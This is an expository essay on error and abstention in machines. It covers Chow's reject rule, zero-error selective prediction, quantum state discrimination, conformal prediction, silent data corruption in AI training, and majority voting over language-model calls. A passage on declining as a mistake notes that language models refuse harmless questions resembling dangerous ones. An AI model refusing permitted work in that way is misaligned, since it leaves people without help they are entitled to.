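The inspection machine takes one noisy reading per part, and the readings average 0 for sound parts and 2 for cracked ones. When c is 0.2, the machine declines to judge any part with a reading between about 0.31 and 1.69. The table shows the results for other values of c.

| Cost of declining | Share of parts the machine declines | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
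| 0.5 or more | 0% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 33.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.05 | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 90.2% | 0.5% |

Even in the last row some answers are wrong, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. Each further refusal also prevents fewer errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, following Chow's 1970 result, that the slope of the trade-off between errors and refusals equals the rejection threshold c. When the machine first starts to decline parts, every two refusals prevent about one error. Once c is down to 0.01, preventing one more error takes about 100 refusals.

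*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares real systems with an ideal one whose confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The inspection machine is right about 84.1% of parts when it answers every time, so with ideal ranking it could answer 84.1% of parts and never err. The paper proves that a system's shortfall from this ideal is at most the sum of three terms, which measure the noise in the cases it accepts, the faults in what it has learned, and its failure to accept the cases it is most likely to get right. At a c of 0.2, the inspection machine answers 66.6% of parts with 93.2% accuracy. It has the exact probabilities and ranks the parts correctly, so its shortfall of 6.8 percentage points comes entirely from the noise.

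Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. If a new cable adds 1.2 to every reading and nobody notices, the machine still declines everything between 0.31 and 1.69, but it now answers for about half of the sound parts and calls 63% of those cracked. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) confirms that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Requiring more confidence for "cracked" than for "sound" would help in this case, but choosing the thresholds that way requires knowing in which direction the probabilities are off.

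### Answering only where every remaining rule agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener wanted certainty instead of a low error rate. Like the halving algorithm, their method starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is right about every case, and strikes out those that conflict with a labelled example. But the machine answers a new case only if all the remaining rules agree on its label, rather than going with the majority. The right rule is always among them, so an answer they all give cannot be wrong.

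Suppose each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "positive" from some unknown cut-off upwards and "negative" below it. The machine has seen 40 labelled examples, of which the largest negative one is 0.42 and the smallest positive one is 0.47. Every cut-off above 0.42 and up to 0.47 fits these examples. Under all of them, numbers up to 0.42 are negative and numbers from 0.47 upwards are positive. If the machine declines to answer between 0.42 and 0.47, it never errs, and it answers 95% of new cases if they are evenly spread.

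For a number inside the gap, such as 0.45, a cut-off of 0.44 gives "positive" and a cut-off of 0.46 gives "negative". Either could be the right rule, so any answer might be false. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, in general, no other strategy that guarantees zero error can answer more cases. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives the best possible coverage as the probability that the remaining rules agree on a case. In the number example, the gap contains on average about 5% of cases after 40 randomly chosen examples and 0.2% after 1,000.

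With some other lists of rules, requiring certainty stops the machine from answering for nearly all parts and prevents hardly any errors. Suppose there are a million equally common kinds of part. One rule labels every kind sound, and each of a million other rules labels a different kind cracked and the rest sound. A machine that has seen 2,100 different kinds, all sound, can answer only for those kinds, about 0.2% of parts, because for any other kind there is still a rule that labels it cracked. A machine that labels every part sound would answer for all of them and be wrong about at most one kind in a million.

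*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes this difficulty with the "star number". This is the size of the largest set of cases where one base rule has, for each case, a rival rule that differs from it only on that case within the set. In the example with a million kinds, the star number is a million. If the star number is finite, the best strategy declines a shrinking share of randomly drawn cases as it sees more of them, whatever their distribution. If it is infinite, no strategy can guarantee this for every distribution.

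El-Yaniv and Wiener studied rules that separate two classes by a straight line, or by its equivalent in more dimensions. They found that for some distributions of cases, a machine that must never err has to decline every case. For others, including mixtures of bell-shaped clusters, it can eventually answer most cases.

There are infinitely many such lines, but the machine doesn't have to list them. It adds the new case to its examples, first with one label and then with the other, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the classes. It declines if both labels are possible and gives the label if only one is.

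A single mislabelled example can break the guarantee. Suppose the true cut-off in the number example is 0.45, but someone labels 0.42 "positive", and the largest number labelled negative is 0.36. The machine then calls everything from 0.42 upwards positive, including the numbers between 0.42 and 0.45, which are negative. It gets about 3% of cases wrong without finding any contradiction in its data. A larger mistake, such as labelling 0.30 "positive", would do less harm, because no cut-off would fit all the data and the machine could report that something was wrong.

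The guarantee also fails if the right rule is not on the list. Suppose numbers between 0.70 and 0.72 should also be classed as negative, perhaps because a machine tool vibrates in that range. If 40 examples are drawn uniformly at random, there is a 45% chance that none falls in this band. Every remaining cut-off then gives "positive" there, so the machine gives that wrong answer too. The rules agree because each has only one boundary, so their agreement is no evidence that the right rule has only one.

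Current research applies the method to neural networks, where the list of rules is harder to state. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) uses the lists of numbers by which a network represents its inputs, and limits how sharply a classifier's scores may change between nearby representations. A label is "forced" if all classifiers that respect this limit and fit the labelled examples agree on it. A certificate that a label is forced holds only for the current representation, so engineers have to recompute it if they train the representation further. If a network represented a cracked part and a sound one by the same numbers, no classifier that used those numbers could be right about both.

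### Two overlapping quantum states

In some physical measurements, an agent can choose between always guessing, with few errors, and sometimes declining to answer, with none. Suppose a source sends single photons, each polarised either vertically or at 60 degrees to the vertical, with equal odds, and a machine has to identify which. Physicists describe how alike the two states are by their overlap s, which here is the cosine of 60 degrees, or 0.5. A measurement can tell the states apart every time if their overlap is 0, but not if it is any larger.

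If the machine has to name one of the two states every time, its lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − √(1 − s²)).

When s is 0.5, this comes to 6.7%. The physicist Carl Helstrom derived this limit, the quantum counterpart of the Bayes error.

The machine can avoid all errors if it may also report "inconclusive". A filter that passes only horizontally polarised light blocks every vertical photon but passes 75% of the photons at 60 degrees, so any photon that gets through must be a 60-degree one. If nothing gets through, the machine reports "inconclusive". This method identifies 37.5% of all photons and makes no errors.

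A better measurement has three outcomes. One never occurs for vertical photons, another never occurs for 60-degree photons, and the third is inconclusive. In 1987 and 1988, Igor Ivanovic, Dennis Dieks and Asher Peres worked out the best measurement of this kind for two equally likely states. The chance of an inconclusive result equals the overlap between them, which is one half here, so the measurement identifies half of the photons and gives no answer for the rest.

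A machine can't get the benefits of both measurements. If it used the error-free measurement and then guessed on the inconclusive half, it would be wrong about 25% of all photons, nearly four times the minimum for forced guesses. The first measurement disturbs the photons, so the machine can't then use the other one instead. Its designers have to decide in advance whether it should always answer and make a few errors, or make none and sometimes decline to answer.

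Sending more copies makes inconclusive results much rarer. If the source sends ten photons with the same polarisation each time, the overlap of the whole group is 0.5¹⁰, and a suitable joint measurement is inconclusive only about 0.1% of the time. The guarantee of zero error assumes that the source produces exactly the two stated polarisations and that the detectors work perfectly. Real detectors occasionally click when no photon arrives, which can cause a wrong identification.

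### What a program that never answers wrongly must leave out

The halting argument shows that a program that must always answer will make some errors. A program can avoid these errors by abstaining, but *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that abstaining has its own limit. The paper calls a system sound if every "yes" or "no" it gives is correct, and says that the system covers a class of questions if it never abstains on them. A system that always abstains is sound but covers nothing, so the important question is how much a sound system can cover.

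A standard construction shows why some classes are out of reach. Call a program a yes-program if it prints "yes" when given its own text, and a no-program if it prints "no". Suppose F is a program that always finishes, outputs "yes" for every yes-program and outputs "no" for every no-program. It may abstain on all other programs. We can use F to write a program D that takes any text and does the following:

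1. It runs F on the text.
2. If F outputs "yes", D prints "no".
3. If F outputs "no" or abstains, D prints "yes".

D can be given its own text as input. If F outputs "yes" for D, then D prints "no", so D is a no-program and F is wrong. If F outputs "no" or abstains, then D prints "yes", so D is a yes-program and F should have output "yes". Therefore no such F can exist, even if it is allowed to abstain on every program outside the two classes. Logicians call the two classes computably inseparable.

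Imamura's own example concerns a consistent formal theory strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. No computable system that always responds can say "yes" to every sentence the theory proves and "no" to every sentence it refutes. A program that searches through all possible proofs would eventually find a proof or refutation of any such sentence, but it would search forever on sentences the theory neither proves nor refutes. A system that always responds must therefore give up on some searches. If it never answers wrongly, any computable rule for giving up will also make it give up on some sentences that have a proof or a refutation.

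The search does cover both kinds of sentence if the system may run for ever instead of abstaining. A user still waiting for an answer then can't tell whether one will come. Imamura also shows that for some more complex pairs of classes, even letting the system run for ever is not enough.

He notes that the obstacle does not apply to decidable theories such as Presburger arithmetic, and he claims no new theorem of computability. The result also does not establish how often a system has to decline to answer in ordinary use.

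### Claiming less instead of nothing

Instead of declining to answer, an agent can often avoid a false answer by making a weaker claim. In *Vitae philosophorum*, the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius tells of the Stoic Sphaerus, who had claimed at the court of King Ptolemy Philopator that a sage never holds mere opinions. The king had wax pomegranates put on the table. Sphaerus mistook them for real ones, and the king announced that Sphaerus had assented to a false impression. Sphaerus replied that he had assented only to the claim that there were good grounds for thinking they were pomegranates.

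That claim was true, but it would also be true of any good enough imitation, so it is little use to someone who is hungry. An interval is usually a better compromise. If the noise in a depth measurement never exceeds 0.5 millimetres, then "between 3.8 and 4.8 millimetres" is always true when the reading is 4.3, but engineers can rarely prove such a limit.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, does not require such a limit. Suppose an inspection machine estimates the depth of cracks, and technicians cut open 99 parts to measure its errors. They sort the errors by size, ignoring direction, and find that the 90th smallest is 0.4 millimetres. When the machine estimates 4.3 millimetres for a new part, it reports an interval from 3.9 to 4.7.

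If the new part comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. There is therefore a 90% chance that its error is among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true depth. This holds for any shape of noise and even if the machine's estimates are poor, though poor estimates lead to wide intervals.

The guarantee is a rate, so about one interval in ten will be false, and nothing shows which ones. A 100% guarantee would require the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist, so the interval would have to include every possible depth.

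The 90% is also an average over all parts. If nine parts in ten are flat and the rest are curved, the intervals could be right for 97% of flat parts and only 27% of curved ones. The guarantee also no longer holds if new parts stop resembling the old ones. For example, an offset that appears the week after the technicians cut open the 99 parts may make most of the intervals false. If the offset was already present when they cut the parts open, it doesn't break the guarantee, because it makes the measured errors larger and so widens the intervals.

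The method also works with labels. The machine gives a set of labels instead of a single answer, and the set contains the right label at the chosen rate. For a doubtful part, the set may be "cracked or sound", which cannot be false but gives the factory the same information as "cannot tell".

### How often language models decline

Models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

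| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors, and its share of correct answers was only two percentage points lower. It was still far from the Stoic ideal, since 54% of the answers it gave were wrong. These error rates are much higher than in everyday use, because SimpleQA was built from questions that earlier models had struggled with.

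Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. On its test of 6,000 factual questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right 53% of the time in November 2025, the best score at that point. In 88% of the remaining cases, or about 41% of all questions, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that this rate had fallen from 88% to about 50% for the model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of correct answers changed little, so the improvement came mostly from declining more often.

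Some questions have no right answer, such as those with a false premise or a missing detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of this kind. Models trained to reason step by step were on average 24% worse at recognising when to abstain than comparable models without this training, even in mathematics and science. Such training usually rewards a correct final answer, so it rarely rewards a model for concluding that there isn't one.

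Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures do not describe the best systems of late 2026, but they show that a model's rate of wrong answers depends heavily on training and can change a lot while its knowledge stays about the same. Users also influence what developers aim for. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) in which many people preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an open admission of ignorance.

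### When declining is itself a mistake

Critics of the ancient Academy objected that someone who never assents to anything could not act. Cicero reports in the *Academica* (trans. H. Rackham, 1933) how Carneades, a later head of the Academy, answered them. A wise man boarding a ship does not know that he will arrive safely, but he goes if a safe arrival is probable, as it is when he is sailing only four miles in calm weather with a good crew and helmsman. He can also answer "yes" or "no" to questions on the same basis, following what seems probable without assenting to it as true.

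An artificial agent can work the same way. A factory that scraps a part because it has a 10% chance of being cracked does not claim that the part is cracked, so nobody has made a false statement if the part turns out to be sound. Similarly, if Carneades's traveller drowns, he has still not held a false belief. Acting on probabilities can keep an agent's judgments free of error, but its actions can still turn out badly.

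Declining also has consequences, because the factory still has to do something with the part. The machine in the last row of the table for Chow's rule declines 90.2% of parts and errs in only 0.5% of its answers. If the factory ships the parts the machine could not classify, it ships about 90% of the cracked ones, and if it scraps them, it throws away about 90% of the sound ones. The machine's error rate doesn't count these parts. Declining is useful only if the factory has something better to do with them, such as sending them to a human inspector or taking more readings.

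Under Chow's rule, a machine should answer whenever its best answer has more than a 1 − c chance of being correct. With two possible answers, one always has at least a 50% chance of being correct, so the machine should never decline if c is above 0.5. A doctor faces this situation when a patient will probably die without immediate treatment. Waiting for certainty is nearly as harmful as choosing the wrong treatment, so the doctor should treat the more likely illness.

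An agent can also decline when its evidence settles the matter. Suppose the machine in the number example declined to label 0.20, even though every remaining cut-off makes that number negative. The machine would give no false label, but it would make a procedural error. Language models do something similar when they refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

Philosophers disagree about whether practical consequences should affect what people believe as well as what they do. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in 1877 that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that seeking truth and avoiding error are separate aims, and that a person who cares only about avoiding error will miss many truths. He thought that in some choices, such as whether to trust a potential friend, waiting for proof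 has the same practical effect as deciding against. Clifford's followers can answer, as Carneades might have, that a person can treat someone as a friend without yet believing that they are one.

For a machine, this dispute matters less than what its operators have arranged to happen when it declines. A driverless car that is unsure whether a school bus is loading children can stop and wait with little harm. If it stops in the fast lane of a motorway because it is unsure about an object, the cars behind may not be able to stop in time.

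## Faults in execution and correction by repetition

A checkers program with a perfect table can still make a bad move if its computer reads the wrong entry. Proofs, tables and rules for declining to answer provide guarantees about a method, but these hold only if the machine carries out the method as written. Physical machines sometimes don't, and Turing called these failures "errors of functioning". The usual remedy is to do the work several times and compare the results. This is very effective when errors occur independently in each run, but does little when the runs tend to go wrong together.

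### Flipped bits and faulty chips

A computer stores numbers as bits, often as tiny electric charges. A particle of cosmic radiation can disturb such a charge and turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the inspection machine stores a depth of 4.3 millimetres as 43 tenths, or 00101011 in binary. If the last bit flips, the depth becomes 4.2 millimetres. If the second bit from the left flips, it becomes 10.7. Either way, the report is wrong even though the probe and the program have no faults.

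Many computers store extra check bits with each word in memory, which let them correct any single flipped bit in the word and detect any two. The check bits protect numbers in storage, but they don't help if the processor calculates a wrong number, because the memory then stores that number as it received it.

A processor may calculate wrongly because of a mistake in its design. In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium chip discovered that it sometimes divided incorrectly because a table built into it was missing five entries. The chip gave 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, when the correct result is 1.33382. Every chip of that design made the same error every time, so repeating the division on three of them would have given the same wrong answer three times.

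A manufacturing defect affects only the chip that has it. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres have defects that the manufacturers' tests missed. The industry expects 500 at most. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives wrong output with no warning. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a similar figure from Meta, about one machine in 1,000. It also cites a six-month test at CERN in 2007, in which 128 megabytes of the 97 petabytes written were permanently corrupted, or roughly one byte in a billion.

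These chips are hard to detect because they usually work. Among processors that Google already knew to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. Manufacturers can rarely afford to test a chip for more than a few minutes. On one type of server, a few days of testing before use found only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Some chips develop defects later, and some err only at certain voltages or temperatures.

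### Silent corruption in AI training

Training a large AI model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so even rare faults are likely to occur. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Ma, Pei and colleagues note in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) that Meta attributed six of these interruptions to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

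A rough calculation gives a similar order of magnitude. At Google's rate, 16,384 chips would include about 16 that corrupt data. Mitra and colleagues found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours in defective AI accelerators. If all 16 chips erred at that rate, the cluster would produce a wrong output about every three days. Operators lower the rate by removing the faulty chips they find, but their counts leave out any corruption they don't notice.

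To see what such faults do, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and ran the same training on each one and on a healthy machine. They fixed the order of every operation, so any difference had to come from the hardware. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values in one part of the calculation were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test. The errors changed each training step by about 5% at most, but over many steps the models' parameters drifted away from those of the healthy machine, even though the usual measure of training progress looked much the same. During fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), some faulty machines caused sudden jumps in error that could ruin the model.

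A chip fault during training can corrupt a model's parameters. Computers that work perfectly will later run those parameters exactly as they are, so the original error of functioning produces wrong answers without any further fault.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes watching for suspicious changes to the parameters and recomputing the latest training step when one appears. This method reduced the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Recomputing works best against a temporary fault, since a chip with a lasting defect may repeat the error.

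Correction by repetition also depends on detecting the fault. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps. It caught 82% of deliberately introduced faults that corrupted 100,000 values at a time, but 42% of those that corrupted only ten.

Artificial faults may also differ from real ones. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to simulate permanent faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre graphics processor. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events changed just one bit, so researchers who test defences by flipping single bits leave out most of these events. Only about 1% of the corrupted results were infinite or "not a number", values that a program can easily recognise as wrong.

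### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In 1952, when computers still ran on vacuum tubes that often failed, the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures on how to build a machine that is more reliable than its parts. He published them in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

The simplest method is to run three copies of a calculation and take the majority answer. Suppose the answer is "yes" or "no" and each copy errs with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is wrong if at least two copies err. The chance that exactly two do is 3p²(1 − p), since there are three ways to choose the copy that is right, and the chance that all three do is p³. Adding these gives

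3p² − 2p³.

If three copies each err independently one time in a thousand, their majority vote is wrong about three times in a million, so tripling the work makes errors more than 300 times rarer. The vote helps only if each copy is wrong less than half the time. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the voter, the device that counts the votes, never fails. If it also gives the wrong output one time in a thousand, the final answer is wrong about 1,003 times in a million, which is slightly worse than using a single copy. One solution is to make the voter much simpler than the copies, so that it fails less often. Another is to use three voters, each of which passes its result to one of the three copies that perform the next stage of the calculation. An error in one voter then affects only one of those copies, and the next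 round of voting corrects it.

Suppose a calculation has 1,000 stages, and each copy and each voter makes an error once in a thousand times. With a single copy and no voting, the chance of at least one error is 63%. With three copies and three voters, each line, made up of a copy and its voter, goes wrong at about 0.2% of stages, and two lines go wrong at the same stage about 12 times in a million. Over 1,000 stages, the chance of failure is about 1.2%.

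For longer calculations, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of thousands of wires that should all carry the same bit, and each logic gate with thousands of gates that take their inputs from randomly chosen wires. A layer of majority gates follows each operation, and each gate in it outputs the bit carried by most of three randomly chosen wires. If 10% of the wires in a bundle are wrong, one layer of working majority gates reduces this to 2.8%, and a second to 0.2%. Faulty gates keep adding new errors, but if they fail rarely enough, the layers remove errors as fast as they appear.

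This method requires a lot of hardware. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 tubes, built from parts that fail once in 200 operations, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for about eight hours between errors. As with Shannon's codes for noisy channels, the error probability can be made as small as desired but not zero. Larger bundles make errors rarer, but most of the wires in a bundle could still fail at once.

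Aircraft and other safety-critical systems often use three computers in place of one. Mitra and colleagues think this uses too much energy, time and chip area for ordinary data centres.

### Language models as unreliable parts

A language model can make mistakes while following instructions even when its chips work perfectly. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes N steps without error with probability pᴺ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this formula to illustrate that, at a success rate of 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half after 69 steps.

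Real models deviate from this formula, because slips within one long answer are related. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three models on eight repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers and reversing lists, with about 200,000 prompts. They propose that a model weighs each earlier piece of text slightly inaccurately, and that these inaccuracies add up until a wrong symbol beats the right one. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such directions, it reduces to

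accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. With r at 0.0001, accuracy is practically 100% at a length of 20, but 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The formula fitted most of their results well, although it failed on one task until they changed the problem. If they are right, a model should do better on many short tasks than on a long one.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined short tasks with voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. Leading models that wrote the whole solution in one answer had usually succeeded with up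 to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

Meyerson and colleagues instead asked the model for one move per call. Each call contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and both were included in the calls for the next step. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, because it had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models they compared in preliminary tests.

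For each step, the system collected replies until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or in the wrong format, and asked again. Each step needed at least three valid replies, so the run took more than three million calls.

The formula for this kind of vote is easy to derive if there is only one competing wrong answer. Let p be the chance that a call is right and k the required lead. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The swapped series ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It contains k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones, so it is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the original. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

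1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each reply has a probability p = 0.999 of being correct, and an answer must lead by k = 3 votes to be accepted, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps. The table shows the effect on the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of only one vote is the same as accepting the first reply.

| Required lead | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of a run without errors |
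|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,049 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ |
| 2 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Each additional vote in the required lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer. If p did not change, a task of a billion steps would therefore need a lead of only four for the same reliability.

The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error in the final solution. Most steps needed only the minimum of three votes, and the number of undecided steps then fell steeply with each round, but step 10,241 took 18 rounds. The calls listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg's list began with 14 and ended with 2. Many replies misread disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it, which the rules forbid. These replies also differed in how they wrote the resulting position. Because the system counted only identical answers together, their votes were split between two answers,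 and the correct one eventually won.

Discarding long or badly formatted replies mattered more than its effect on the average error rate suggests. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but they were too rare to change the average much. Meyerson and colleagues also counted the steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been one or two such steps at most. There were many more when they accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when they discarded both.

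### What the experiment supplied

Each call included a strategy that left the model little to work out. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. People had also divided the task into steps and written the program that passed the position from one step to the next. The run therefore tested execution, because the model was given both the plan and the observations.

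The position given to each call was exact, although the calls could still misread it, as they did at step 10,241. If the position had come from a camera system that misidentified disk 8 as disk 9, every call would have received the same error. The replies might then have agreed on a wrong move, and requiring a larger lead in the vote would not have helped. Voting removes slips that occur after the calls receive their input, but not errors in the input they share.

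The program that read the replies rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so a reply that lost a disk never reached the vote. It did not check whether the move was legal, although a few more lines of code would have been enough. An ordinary program of similar length could have solved the whole puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to find out whether calls to a language model could be combined reliably over so many steps.

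In a preliminary experiment, the system divided the task by itself. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into smaller problems, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. These tasks are far shorter than the puzzle, but the system had to do some of the planning.

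### Independent programmers, shared failures

Voting between copies of one program cannot correct a bug in the program. Engineers have therefore tried having several teams write separate programs for the same task, hoping they would make different mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs.

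The programs were reliable, with six of the 27 never failing and the average program failing on about 700 inputs in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same unusual cases, such as points lying on a straight line.

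Even so, a majority vote of three programs failed on about 37 inputs in a million on average, 19 times fewer than a single program. If the failures had been independent, it would have failed on about 1.5 in a million. Critics objected that the students had not followed the strict procedures that supporters of the method recommend. That might explain some of the shared failures, but the difficult inputs would still have been difficult under different procedures.

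Let q be the chance that a copy errs on a particular question, and let p be the average of q over all questions. Even if two copies err independently on each question, the share of questions on which both err is the average of q². This equals p² plus the variance of q, so it exceeds p² whenever some questions are harder than others.

Suppose a model errs 90% of the time on one question in a thousand and 0.01% of the time on the rest. Its average error rate is 0.1%, the same as in the earlier calculation for three copies. But a majority vote of three is now wrong about 972 times in a million instead of three, because it nearly always fails on the hard question. Adding more votes would make it fail on that question even more often.

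*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes another system that divides tasks and votes on the answers. It assumes that errors are independent because each call uses a different random seed. Different seeds can make the calls independent on a given question, but because questions differ in difficulty, this doesn't justify multiplying average error rates.

### How much language models err together

Using several different models does not fully solve this problem, because their errors are related too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, and when each model was more accurate individually.

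*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors and this correlation reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were uncorrelated.

Part of this correlation may come from unpredictable outcomes rather than a shared weakness. If three good forecasters each give an event a 60% chance and it does not happen, all three are off by the same amount because nobody could have known the outcome. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that unpredictability is not the whole explanation. But those figures come from other research, and the comparison is fair only if the questions were about equally unpredictable.

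Rathva (2026) ran a much smaller experiment on competition mathematics, where the answers don't depend on chance. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* reports the results of giving 15 problems to three models. Majority voting corrected no errors and turned one right answer into a wrong one. On one problem, all three models made the same invalid simplification and answered 196 instead of 756. This is weak evidence about voting in general, because most of the errors occurred when a model reached its length limit before finishing, and each model was wrong on at least 73% of the problems. At an error rate of 75%, a majority vote of three models would be wrong 84% of the time even if their errors were independent.

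Errors at successive steps can also be correlated. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites repeated runs of AI agents in which a departure from the usual sequence of actions was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance of another departure at the next step. Difficult tasks may partly explain this, since they cause errors at many steps. The paper models a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In this model, whether an agent avoids irreversible failure over a long run depends mainly on how often it detects a contaminated state and recovers from it.

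### Where step-by-step voting breaks down

In *LEAD* (2026), Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé tried a similar method on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. The player has a row of n red and n blue pieces with one empty cell between them, and has to swap the two colours by sliding pieces forward or jumping them over a piece of the other colour. As in the million-step experiment, the model received a strategy and the exact position, and made one move per call. *LEAD* reports these success rates for OpenAI's o4-mini.

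| Pieces per colour | Moves needed | One reply per step | Voting with a lead of three | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With voting, GPT-4.1 mini completed more than a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi, but o4-mini could not complete 195 in Checkers Jumping. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step, so correct answers always far outnumbered wrong ones. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. On those steps, voting tends to select the wrong answer, and each later call starts from the wrong position without any record of how it arose.

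Most of the errors on the hardest steps were copying errors. When a red piece joined a long block of red pieces, o4-mini often left one out. GPT-5.2, a newer model, tended to add a blue piece to a long blue block. A program that counted the pieces would have caught both mistakes, as the program in the million-step experiment rejected positions with a missing disk. Pushkin and Abbé did not add such a check to their voting, and they doubt that discarding suspicious replies would catch systematic errors in general.

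The paper's own remedy, lookahead, gives the model more context when a step looks difficult. The system first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the replies agree. Otherwise, it asks for series of eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it. It rejects any series that conflicts with the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. Starting earlier can help considerably. With 15 pieces per colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

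Lookahead can't correct an error when all the first replies give the same wrong move, because the system then skips it. This happened often enough with GPT-5.2 at 17 pieces per colour that Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 replies per step to make a different one likely. Lookahead also took almost five times as many tokens as ordinary voting when o4-mini was tested with 13 pieces per colour.

The models mostly had trouble with different steps, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining them. A vote among different models could succeed where repeated calls to one model fail. Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the question between calls, which might prevent one phrasing from causing the same mistake each time. The benefit of both ideas depends on how many errors remain shared. The finding that more accurate models agree more often when they err suggests that mixing models may help less as they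 improve.

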